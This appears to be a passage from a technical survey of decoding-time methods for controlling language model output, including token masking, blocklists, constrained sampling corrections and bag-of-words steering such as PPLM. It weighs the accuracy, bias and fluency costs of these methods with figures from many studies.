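| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | gpt-oss | 6.7% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 4.6% |

In five of the six rows, masked descriptions were easier to guess than prompted ones. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a mask pushes the model toward less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes it overly cautious and vague. Leaked answers may explain part of the advantage for gpt-oss-20b, but they probably explain little of it for gemma-3-4b-it, which leaked the target in 1.5% of descriptions under both prompting and the fixed mask.

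The methods ranked in the same order with human guessers, who found the target from 38.1% of the descriptions written under a mask or word check and 23.4% of the prompted ones. These percentages correspond to 24 of 63 descriptions and 15 of 64, so chance could account for the gap. People did far better with descriptions by other people, finding the target from 85% of those written with time to think and 95% of the spontaneous ones.

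Masking also did some harm. About 6% of the masked descriptions that people read switched into another language, while none of the prompted ones did. One masked description of semolina fluently described a small, salty drop of liquid, like a tear. Still, the study does not support the idea that masking always makes text worse than an instruction would.

### Telling a model not to use a word

Rana measured when a plain instruction not to use a word fails. The test gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one natural answer each, such as "The capital of France is", and required an answer of exactly one word. Rana first measured the probability of the expected word, then added an instruction not to use it and drew 16 answers per prompt.

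| Probability of the word without the instruction | Answers that used it anyway |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 44% |

The instruction was least reliable for the words the model was most likely to write. Naming the forbidden word in the instruction sometimes raised its probability. This happened in 27% of failures, which Rana defines as prompts where the model's single most likely answer broke the rule, and in 13% of successes. Rana suggests naming a category instead, such as "do not mention any cities", but has not tested whether this helps.

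These failure rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary writing. A model that must answer in one word cannot paraphrase, and Qwen2.5-7B is small and old by current standards. In the Taboo test, where models could use 30 words, gpt-oss-20b followed the prompt 97.4% of the time when it could reason.

A mask works equally well for every row of Rana's table because it sets a token's probability to zero, however high it was before. But the resulting answer can still be wrong. If "Paris" is masked and only one word is allowed, the decoder has to pick the next-ranked word, which may be "Lyon".

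### Why masking differs from sampling only clean texts

A masked model's distribution over texts differs from the base model's distribution with the bad texts removed, because a mask acts only when a banned word could come next. Suppose an answer about the father opens with either A, "The easiest way is to", or B, "A good start is to", each with a probability of 0.5. The next word is "trick" 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B, and the mask bans only "trick".

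| Opening | Probability | Probability of opening this way and avoiding "trick" | Share of clean texts | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 10% | 50% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 90% | 50% |

If one sampled many answers from the base model and kept only the clean ones, a tenth of them would open with A. With masking, half still open with A, because neither opening contains a banned word and the mask has no effect until the opening is complete. After A, the decoder is limited to continuations that the base model used only 10% of the time, so clean texts that begin with A appear ten times as often as they did in the base model.

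*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) demonstrates the effect with an artificial model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. One test bans every string beginning with A except AAC, which leaves 19 strings, so AAC should appear about 5% of the time. A masked decoder writes it about a third of the time, because it still starts with A one time in three and AAC is then the only string allowed.

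In real text, this can lead to dead ends. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may be longer than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no sensible way to continue.

Banning letters visibly damaged the text in an experiment by Melcer and colleagues. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct for short texts that avoid one vowel, such as a history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a". Masked decoding produced phrases like "computionl modeles for intelligencen" and sometimes substituted Cyrillic letters that look like the banned one. In instructions for tying a tie without an "i", it produced the word "necktube". Four AI researchers rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Masked texts averaged 3.56 and unrestricted ones 4.68, although every unrestricted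 text used the forbidden letter.

Banning a vowel is an extreme case because it interferes with nearly every sentence. A ban on two rare words would rarely affect the output. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) even describes ruling out invalid outputs as a gain with almost no downside, but its evidence comes mainly from letter puzzles, with only a preliminary experiment on filtering prohibited content. The rule's accuracy also matters. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), constraints that wrongly excluded valid code pushed models toward unlikely programs, and fewer programs worked. The Taboo card that lost "per" and "la" had the same kind of faulty rule.

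### Correcting the distortion

For a short blocklist, the simplest correction is rejection sampling. The program generates a complete answer, discards it if it contains a banned word, and starts again. The answers it keeps have exactly the same relative probabilities as they did in the original model. In the example with A and B, half of all answers contain no banned word, so it takes two attempts on average.

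The number of attempts needed to generate an answer that follows the rule grows quickly with the answer's length. If each token has a probability *p* of breaking the rule, an answer of *d* tokens takes about 1 / (1 − *p*)ᵈ attempts. For 200 tokens, that is 7 or 8 attempts when *p* is 1% and more than 28,000 when *p* is 5%.

A better decoder would look ahead when choosing each token. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains the correction using *c*, the probability that the base model will produce a valid text if it continues freely from a given prefix. A token's correct probability is proportional to its base probability times the *c* of the prefix it creates. Openings A and B each have a base probability of 0.5, and their *c* values are 0.1 and 0.9, so the products are 0.05 and 0.45, and A's correct probability is 10%. But nobody knows *c* for a real model,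 and computing it exactly would mean considering every possible continuation.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park and colleagues introduced ASAp, an algorithm that gradually learns how much of each prefix's probability leads to valid text. ASAp samples a text and, if it is invalid, subtracts its probability from every prefix that led to it and starts over. Suppose the first sample is A followed by "trick", with a probability of 0.45. ASAp lowers A from 0.50 to 0.05 while B stays at 0.50, so A's share falls from 50% to 9%. Once ASAp has also sampled B followed by "trick" and lowered B to 0.45, A's share is exactly 10%.

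ASAp works well when a few bad texts account for most of the problem. When the problem is spread across many texts, ASAp has to find them one at a time, and it can take thousands of samples before the proportions start to improve. In the test with banned vowels, it usually reached its limit of 2,000 model calls after a few words, and its texts averaged 1.72 for quality.

AprAD, a method from Melcer and colleagues, avoids the full restart. It makes the same subtraction but then goes back only part of the way, usually to a recent point where the model had several good options. A masked decoder goes back a single token. AprAD does not reproduce the correct proportions exactly, but its texts without a vowel averaged 4.52, close to the 4.68 for unrestricted text. It used 4.2 model calls for each token it kept, compared with one for masking.

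The benefit was smaller in code, where the rule banned calls to functions that do not exist. On the tasks where the methods gave different programs, a 15-billion-parameter model passed the tests on 21.4% of attempts without the rule, 22.1% with masking and 25.9% with AprAD, which used only 8% more computation. Once a model has written half of a nonexistent name, masking can only finish the name differently, whereas AprAD can go back to the point before the name began.

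Lipkin and colleagues' method writes several drafts at once and uses *Z* to decide which to keep. For example, suppose 50 of 100 masked drafts open with A and 50 with B, and *Z* at the next word is 0.1 for the A drafts and 0.9 for the B drafts. Weighting each draft by its *Z* gives the A drafts a total of 5 and the B drafts 45, so A again ends up with 10% of the weight. The program then resamples, copying drafts with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

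A fixed blocklist makes *Z* easy to compute. It is harder when the rule is a program that has to check each of 100,000 or more tokens. Lipkin and colleagues therefore use adaptive rejection sampling, which draws a token, checks only that one and, if the rule forbids it, crosses it off and draws again. This gives the same distribution as masking. To estimate *Z*, the decoder keeps drawing until it finds a second allowed token, then calculates:

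*Ẑ* = (1 − *ψ*) / (*n* + 1)

Here *ψ* is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and *n* is the total number of rejections. With "trick" and "force" banned, a run that draws "trick", "respect" and "ask" gives (1 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.44, while a run with no rejections gives 1. Single estimates are rough, but their average over all possible runs is exactly the true value, 0.80.

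On a task of matching text patterns, this took 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 6.91 for checking the whole vocabulary. The weights then improved accuracy on three of five tasks, at a price in time:

| Task | No constraint | Constraint at each step | Five weighted drafts | Seconds, one draft and five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53% | 57% | 61% | 1.1 and 5.3 |
| Structured data (JSON) | 68% | 78% | 90% | 3.8 and 10.5 |
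| Inferring a goal | 3% | 18% | 53% | 0.8 and 2.6 |
| Designing molecules | 15% | 57% | 57% | 0.6 and 1.5 |
| Matching patterns | 57% | 99% | 99% | 0.1 and 0.4 |

The last two tasks gained nothing because their step-by-step rules already allowed a prefix only if it had some valid ending. None of the five tasks involves ordinary prose, so the size of the benefit for advice about the father is unknown.

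*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) instead masks any token that cannot lead to valid text within the remaining length. This alone does little for a word ban, since almost every opening can be completed without a banned word, and A would stay at 50%. A second version adds a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model of text, to estimate how likely a valid ending is.

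*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the single most probable text is NP-hard when each position has its own list of allowed tokens, so no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. The proof relies on a model built to encode logic puzzles, so good approximations may still be possible for everyday language. But even an exact method would only exclude the base model's texts that contain listed words, so it could still return "Book the room and tell him afterwards".

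## Why word bans miss abstract values

The general argument against using word bans to protect a value has three premises:

1. Whether a text respects a value depends on what the whole text says or does in its setting.
2. A blocklist checks single words or short phrases and ignores the setting.
3. The same words appear in texts that respect the value and in texts that violate it.

If all three premises hold, a list will both let through text that violates the value (a false pass) and block text that respects it (a false stop). The argument depends on the premise about shared words. If every manipulative answer contained a word that no respectful answer used, banning those words would work perfectly. How often a list fails is therefore an empirical question, and the rate can vary between values.

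### Both errors in the father's case

With "trick" and "force" masked, the model can still output "insist until he gives in" as advice to the family. Banning "insist" and its other forms would also block "If he insists on staying, put a second rail on the stairs". Adding a word to the list can reduce its false passes but never its false stops, and the reverse is true of removing a word.

Now suppose the father is drunk and looking for his car keys. Most people would accept "force him to hand over the keys" as good advice, because he could kill someone. These invented probabilities show how a ban on "force" changes the answer after "You should":

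| Next word | Likely continuation | Base | "Force" masked | Penalty of 2 on "force" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| force | him to hand over the keys | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 |
| ask | him for the keys | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| let | him drive | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A decoder has to write something else in place of a banned word, whereas a moderator can remove a comment without replacing it. Here, the ban doubles the chance of the worst advice. Using a penalty instead hardly helps.

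A developer could try to make the list account for some of the context by banning phrases or by using different lists for different situations. Banning "tell him afterwards" would still block harmless advice about a surprise party and miss "let him know once it's done". Switching lists when the father is drunk requires a program that can tell from the conversation that he is drunk, and most of the judgment would then come from that program instead of the list. The decoder also has to accept or reject "forcing" in "Forcing him to move would be wrong" before it has written the words that make the sentence harmless.

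### What a list lets through

Text can demean people in polite words. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as an example the claim that most members of a group are poor because they don't value education. The claim comes from ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 machine-generated statements about minority groups, and contains no word that belongs on a blocklist. In *Latent Hatred* (2021), a dataset of 22,584 tweets from hate groups, only 3.2% of the hateful tweets contain an expletive. The dataset was designed to capture coded and indirect hate, so the figure for hate speech in general is probably higher.

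In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested a blocklist during decoding. They kept GPT-2 from producing any word on a public list of profanity and slurs, and had it write 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective API. For comparison, the last column gives results for GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic documents.

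| Prompt | GPT-2 | With word filter | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Non-toxic | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Toxic | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The filter did little, although this measure somewhat understates its effect. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, a fall from 0.88 to 0.81 over 25 attempts would mean that the share of toxic continuations fell by a fifth, from about 8.1% to 6.4%. The same calculation gives a fall of about a seventh for non-toxic prompts. Most of the toxic continuations remained after the filter blocked the listed words.

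A larger audit by Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found a similar pattern. The team sent messages from four hate speech datasets to AutoMod, the tool that filters chat on the streaming site Twitch. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall, but only 6% and 7% in the two datasets of implicit hate. The team then took 110 offensive messages without slurs that AutoMod had missed and replaced the targeted group's name with a slur, and AutoMod caught all 110. AutoMod uses machine learning, so this is not a test of a blocklist, but the tool evidently relies on slurs much as a blocklist would.

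### What a list stops

Some settings require words that would be offensive elsewhere. Trache gives the example of a patient who needs explicit terms for body parts or pain to describe symptoms. A model with those words masked could not repeat the symptoms back to check them, and might use a vaguer word that points to the wrong organ.

Quotation causes similar trouble, because someone who condemns an insult often has to repeat it. Philosophers call this mentioning words, as distinct from using them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether classifiers respect this distinction. One example is a reply that traces the charge that Jews are "born greedy" to medieval stereotypes. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly marked 20% of such replies as hateful, and GPT-4, the most accurate model tested, wrongly marked 8.9%.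 Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors, but no explanation can improve a blocklist, because the insult and the reply contain the same offending words. In the father's case, a ban on "force" would stop the model from writing "He feels that you are trying to force him out", a sentence the family may need to read.

Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them as empowering or affectionate. To test how Twitch's AutoMod handles acceptable uses, Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences, some of them educational or empowering, using 20 sensitive terms that are not slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. They note that a streamer could permit the terms manually, but that hateful messages using them might then get through too.

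Most of this evidence comes from text that people wrote or that researchers requested for a test. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports a case from a model's ordinary output, in which OpenAI's early content filter flagged a positive statement containing the word "lesbian" as "unsafe".

### When both sides use the same words

Lists of banned words do worst when two legitimate values conflict, as with Schwartz's opposing pairs. For example, "His safety matters more than his choice" puts security first, while "His choice matters more than his safety" puts autonomy first. Both sentences contain the same words, so any list of single words must block both or neither.

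Real arguments are seldom such exact mirror images, but opponents share a lot of wording. In 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply, Gligorić and colleagues found that the longest shared run of words averaged 3.44 words. Replies often quote what they answer, so two independent arguments about a care home would probably share shorter runs, but both would still have to include "home", "safe", "alone" and "decide".

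Sometimes people disagree even about a single kind of text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from a training corpus, and what harm might come from keeping or removing it. The researchers sorted the answers into categories:

| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
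|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Keeps sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies a racial group | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Expresses a viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behavior | 35 | Gives practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hateful or discriminatory | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

The researchers classed one advertisement for sexual services as treating sex workers as goods, while an annotator wanted to keep another because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Better word lists would not resolve this conflict, because someone first has to decide which concern should take priority.

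### Who bears the false stops

The best-known study of a blocklist's side effects is about filtering training data, not decoding. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what a blocklist had removed from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a large collection of web text for training language models. C4's creators had deleted every document that contained any word from a public list that included "porn", "sex" and several slurs.

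In a sample of 100,000 documents deleted by the word list, only 31% fell into largely sexual topic groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. By that count the list was right more often than wrong, but it still removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

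The gap between dialects was much larger. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialect labels, so individual ones may be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text.

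These percentages would not carry over to decoding, because C4's filter removed a whole document for one blocked word, whereas a decoder only has to choose a different word. But the blocklist would restrict vocabulary just as much. A decoder with "sex" on its blocklist could not write "same-sex marriage", and banning words that are ordinary in one dialect would make the model worse at writing in that dialect.

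Newer web text shows a similar pattern. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the C4 list to pages collected in August 2024. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonized countries or minorities, the figures were 3% for women and 1.6% for men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women removed, so part of the gap reflects what the list was meant to catch. Other matches were plainly mistakes, such as "married to", which was among the five most frequent matches from a second list, built to detect hate speech.

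Stranisci and colleagues found that the C4 list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the rates were 61.4% and 47.3%. These rates are high because every sentence in the comparison had already triggered at least one of four filters. They show which groups the list flags more often, but not how often it would flag them in ordinary text. The two students judged some of the filter-flagged sentences and would have kept 88.5% of them. That figure probably overstates the error rate, since the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

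### The case for lists

Some norms are about specific text. A company may forbid its model to print a customer's card number or an outdated product name. A list of banned text states such a norm directly rather than by proxy, because printing the text is itself the violation. The Taboo game has the same kind of rule, which helps explain why masking did well there.

Whether a slur is harmful depends on the speaker and the setting. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labeled by at least five members of the targeted community. By majority label, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, to express pride or solidarity. A blocklist with these three slurs would stop all 300 posts, including about 177 reclaimed uses. However, the annotators had to assume that each poster belonged to the community,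 so the share would be lower if some were outsiders.

A ban on slurs is easier to defend for a language model than for a forum. The model belongs to none of the communities that reclaim slurs, so its developer can reasonably decide that it should never use one in its own voice. The ban becomes a problem when the model has to mention a slur, for example to translate a novel or help a user report abuse.

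Masking the words on a list also adds almost no computation per token. By contrast, PPLM, the decoding method that reduced toxicity most in Gehman and colleagues' tests, took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

Anyone can read a published word list, find an entry such as "married to" and delete it. Dodge and colleagues could measure the harm done by the C4 list because both the list and an unfiltered version of the corpus were public. Most developers no longer publish their filtering scripts or results, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports. Some trained moderation systems are just as hard to inspect. Chance and Chang tried to correct several of them by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. They could not do this with LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard, whose decision criteria were also among the hardest to inspect.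 WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

Replacing a list with a classifier does not guarantee better judgment, either. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services relied heavily on identity words such as "black", missed implicit hate and blocked too much counterspeech. In Chance and Chang's study, no system's agreement with community members exceeded 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the definitions helped some systems and made others worse. With ShieldGemma, it lowered the violation scores of both reclaimed and derogatory posts without making the system much better at telling them apart.

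These results are evidence against particular classifiers more than evidence for word lists. A classifier can at least use the surrounding text, and newer models may use it better. A list will make the same mistake about a quoted insult no matter how much the language model improves.

A word list is most defensible as a last layer behind a method that evaluates meaning. Twitch seems to use a similar arrangement in reverse order. In tests by Shukla and colleagues, some messages, most of them containing specific slurs, vanished before reaching AutoMod, and the researchers suspect an earlier blocklist. A second layer can catch what the first one misses, but it also adds its own false stops. For example, a list of explicit words would block a patient's description of symptoms that the main method had correctly allowed. The list should therefore be short and limited to text that the service would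 never have a good reason to print.

### Hard rules and rules about words

A hard rule allows no exceptions, but it can restrict something other than particular words, such as length. In *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) required news summaries of at most ten words. With an instruction alone, Falcon-7B-instruct met the limit in 16% of its summaries and MPT-7B-instruct in 3%. The researchers then added a search that extended each candidate by up to 32 tokens and favored those that stayed within the limit. This raised the rates to 73% and 53%, so the method still often failed to enforce the rule.

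Deciding whether an answer respects the father takes a judge, not just a program that counts words. Huang and colleagues also note that many measures of such aims do not work on unfinished text, the problem that outcome filters address. An advice service could still adopt the hard rule "never help deceive a competent person about where they will live" and have a model check each complete answer, though the rule would hold only as often as the model was right. Masking the token "trick" always blocks that token, but it enforces a different rule, one that allows "tell him afterwards" and forbids "don't let anyone trick him into signing". The argument from context is a reason not to ban the word "trick", but it does not justify relaxing the ban on deceiving him.

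## Steering with a bag of words

A bag of words is an unordered list of words that signal a topic or attribute. Steering with one makes the listed words more likely, whereas a blocklist can only remove words. The simplest method, weighted decoding, adds a bonus to the logits of the listed words. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM, 2019) instead changes what the model has stored about the text so far, which changes the logits.

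### Weighted decoding

For the care-home question, suppose the bag contains "respect" and "ask", and the decoder adds 1 to the logit of each. Their combined probability rises from 0.55 to 0.77. If the decoder instead adds 2.4, their odds against the other words are multiplied by 11, and their combined probability rises to 0.93.

| Token | Base | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| respect | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
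| ask | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| insist | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| trick | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| force | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The probabilities of the three unlisted words all shrink by the same factor, so "insist" loses the same share of its probability as "trick". A good word that the developer forgot to list, such as "listen", would lose that share too.

A fixed bonus is also hard to set for longer texts. Suppose a listed word has a 1% chance of appearing at each position, so it appears about once in 100 tokens. The larger bonus raises that chance to 10%, and the word appears about ten times. A bonus small enough to prevent this repetition may have no visible effect on a short answer. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) note in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* that weighted decoding easily produces unrelated replies when the weight is wrong.

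### Changing the model's memory

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM and tested it on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. PPLM relies on how a transformer, the standard design for language models, stores information about earlier text. For every earlier token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value" (a technical term unrelated to human values), which the model uses to compute the next token.

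PPLM repeats four steps for each token it writes:

1. It runs the model as usual and calculates the bag's score, log(Σ P(*w*)), where the sum covers every word *w* in the bag. In the example, the score is log(0.55) = −0.60. The highest possible score is 0, when the bag has all the probability.
2. It calculates the gradient of that score, which gives the direction in which to change each number in the memory so that the score rises fastest.
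3. It moves the memory a small step in that direction, then recalculates the gradient and moves again. Dathathri and colleagues made three updates per token for bags of words and ten for trained classifiers.
4. It runs the model from the changed memory and draws the next token from the new probabilities.

The update in step 3 is:

Δ*H* ← Δ*H* + α *g* / ‖*g*‖^γ

Here Δ*H* is the total change to the memory and starts at zero, *g* is the gradient, and ‖*g*‖ is its length. The exponent γ sets how much this length affects the step size. Because alpha acts here on the memory instead of the logits, its effect on any one logit is hard to predict.

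The gradient is easiest to understand at the logits, before PPLM propagates it back to the memory. For a word in the bag, it equals the word's share of the bag's probability minus the word's overall probability. For "respect", that is 0.30/0.55 − 0.30, or about 0.25, and for "ask" it is about 0.20. For an unlisted word, it is minus the word's probability, which gives −0.25 for "insist", −0.12 for "trick" and −0.08 for "force". The method pushes hardest against "insist" only because the base model gave it the highest probability of the three, and the score doesn't account for "trick" being worse.

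### Guards against nonsense and repetition

Without limits, these updates would soon find text that scores well and makes no sense. PPLM has several guards, each against a different failure.

Each update also includes a KL term, with a weight of 0.01, that penalizes divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions. This discourages changes to the memory that make the bag words more likely by disrupting the rest of the distribution.

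Blending protects against individual tokens that do not fit the sentence. PPLM combines the two distributions by multiplying powers of their probabilities, then rescales the results to sum to one:

P(token) ∝ P_steered(token)^*b* × P_base(token)^(1 − *b*)

Dathathri and colleagues found that values of *b* from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the updates raise the probability of the unlikely one from 0.0001 to 0.5. Blending lowers it to 0.28 when *b* is 0.9 and to 0.14 when *b* is 0.8. Both are still far above the base probability, so blending makes a bad token less likely but doesn't rule it out.

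PPLM also has safeguards against repetition. When it steers with a bag of words, the goal is for a bag word to appear at least once, not at every step. PPLM therefore divides each update by a power of the largest gradient norm so far, rather than of the current norm, which keeps updates small where a bag word is unlikely. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens also prevented loops in examples that had fallen into them.

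PPLM can also generate ten texts, discard those with too many repeated words and phrases, and rank the rest by their score for the attribute. Texts in which the steering had little effect then rank low.

Even with these guards, steering too strongly can make the text repetitive. Dathathri and colleagues steered texts beginning "The potato" with a bag of science words. At a strength of 0.01, the model generated a readable, if dubious, report about research into the potato's health effects. At 0.05 it began to repeat the word "experiment", and at 0.1 it generated almost nothing else. Such repetition raises the bag's score, which measures only how much probability the listed words have.

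### Steering GPT-2 toward seven topics

In the main test, Dathathri and colleagues used bags of words for science, the military, law, computers, space, politics and religion. For each variant of the method, they generated 420 texts, three for each pairing of a topic with one of 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary". Annotators compared pairs of texts for relevance to the topic and rated the fluency of each text from 1 to 5.

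| Method | On topic | Perplexity | Rated fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.1% | 39.9 | 3.60 |
| Unsteered, ranked | 15.8% | 38.4 | 3.68 |
| PPLM | 46.9% | 43.6 | 3.39 |
| PPLM, ranked | 51.7% | 44.0 | 3.52 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 32.1 | 3.48 |

Changing the memory quadrupled the share of texts on topic but made the texts somewhat less fluent. Ranking alone did little, because ten unsteered texts often included none on the right topic. Even with both, nearly half the texts were off topic.

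The comparison with weighted decoding is less certain. Weighted decoding's 35.7% comes from a separate round of pairs, in which ranked PPLM scored 47.8%, a gap of 12 points. Dathathri and colleagues also report results for it at only one strength, the factor of 11, and a tuned bonus might have done better. Its reported perplexity of 32.1 is also doubtful, because the results for the seven topics average 42.

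The better method also depended on the topic. For law, weighted decoding put 63.3% of texts on topic, compared with 40.6% for ranked PPLM. For space, the figures were 10.0% and 45.0%. The word lists may explain part of this. The law bag has more than 100 entries, including everyday words such as "case", "family" and "order", while the space bag has 18, most of them rare in ordinary prose. A rare word is still unlikely to appear after its probability is multiplied by 11.

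### Why related words rise too

Weighted decoding makes only the listed words more likely. PPLM cannot do this, because the model computes every logit from the same memory. A change that makes "laws" and "research" more likely also makes the memory more like that of a text about science, which raises the probability of many other words. In one science sample, the model wrote "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", its first word from the bag.

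A decoder can also get this effect while working on the logits. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, start with a complete draft and use the gradient of a constraint to propose a guide token for each position. The decoder then rewrites the text, penalizing each candidate token by the distance between its embedding (the list of numbers the model stores for that token) and the guide token's embedding. Tokens with similar embeddings tend to have related meanings, so words related to the guide token tend to get smaller penalties. The method repeats this cycle several times and keeps the best draft.

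Raising the probability of related words helps steer text toward a topic, but it can both help and hurt when the target is a value. "Choose" and "forbid" occur in many of the same discussions, so raising the probability of one may also raise the other's.

### Sentiment and toxicity

Dathathri and colleagues reasoned that some attributes are hard to express as a list of words, so for sentiment they replaced the bag with a small classifier trained on film reviews. They generated 45 positive and 45 negative texts with each method.

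| Method | Correct sentiment | Rated fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Unsteered, best of ten | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| PPLM | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of ten | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Before ranking, PPLM reduced fluency by 0.75 points, but perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8. Choosing the best of ten unsteered texts worked about as well as PPLM alone and did not harm fluency. Unsteered GPT-2 already wrote negative texts fairly often, so a sample of ten usually included at least one. Steering was most useful for text the model rarely wrote by itself. PPLM alone raised the positive share from 3.7% to 41.5%, but the negative share only from 34.8% to 37.8%.

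The same may apply to the father. Ranking ten answers could be enough if three in ten unsteered answers respect his wishes, but it would rarely help if only one in a thousand does.

To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier on Jigsaw's toxic comments and moved the memory in the direction that lowered the classifier's toxicity score. They first tested the method on ten adversarial triggers, nonsensical strings that other researchers had optimized to provoke racist output. Volunteers labeled 318 of 500 unsteered texts toxic (63.6%), compared with 23 of 500 steered texts (4.6%).

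The results for ordinary prompts were much weaker. Toxic texts fell from 5 to 3 out of 50 after "Asians" and from 6 to 2 after "Jews", but rose from 4 to 5 after "Blacks". All three changes could be due to chance, so this test cannot establish that the method reduces toxicity for ordinary prompts, or that it increased toxicity after "Blacks". Later researchers retested PPLM on far more ordinary prompts.

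### Writing a bag for autonomy

A bag of words for the father's autonomy might contain "choose", "choice", "decide", "prefer", "consent", "wishes", "respect" and "ask". The sentence "You have no choice but to decide for him" contains two of these words but overrides his wishes, while "What would he like to do?" leaves the decision with him but contains none of them.

The bonus cannot depend on who is deciding. Suppose the model gives "decide" a probability of 0.40 after "Let him" and 0.20 after "You and your sister should". A bonus of 1 raises the first probability to 0.64, which makes the model more likely to say the father should decide. But it also raises the second to 0.40, which doubles the chance that the model tells his children to decide for him.

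The other words have the same problem. For example, "respect" can lead to "Respect your sister's decision to move him". Adding phrases to the bag would not work, because its score uses only the probability of the next token. Even for a single long word such as "self-determination", favoring the first token could produce "selfish" instead.

PPLM's politics bag contains both "liberty" and "totalitarian", as well as "democracy" and "fascism". Its religion bag contains "choice" and "control". These words suit a topic list, since an essay against fascism is still about politics. A bag for autonomy would likewise produce more text about autonomy, including arguments for restricting it. Changing the memory might not help, since a guide to gaining legal control over an unwilling parent also discusses choice, consent and wishes.

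Such a bag might still be useful if the model's answers discuss only prices and stairs. A mild push could get the model to mention what the father wants. The push wouldn't determine whether the advice respects his wishes, but a separate check could judge that.

Researchers have compiled word lists for moral concepts. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary contains about 32 expert-selected words for each of five moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as care and fairness. A later extended version links 3,270 words to the foundations by probability. *MoVa* (2025) tested 88 words shared by three moral dictionaries by putting them in the prompt of a language model that classified moral content. The final list dropped the 33 words that made classification worse and added 44 others. The test covered recognizing values rather than steering toward them, but it suggests that agreement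 among dictionaries is a poor reason to trust a word as a signal.

### Word lists on newer models

PPLM was originally tested on GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely follow instructions. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) retested it with three classifiers for each attribute, again using GPT-2. PPLM produced the right sentiment in 73.8% of texts, compared with 90.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 with a simple prompt. PPLM scored 72.1% on topic, but its bags of words covered only science and technology, the easiest of the four topics in the study.

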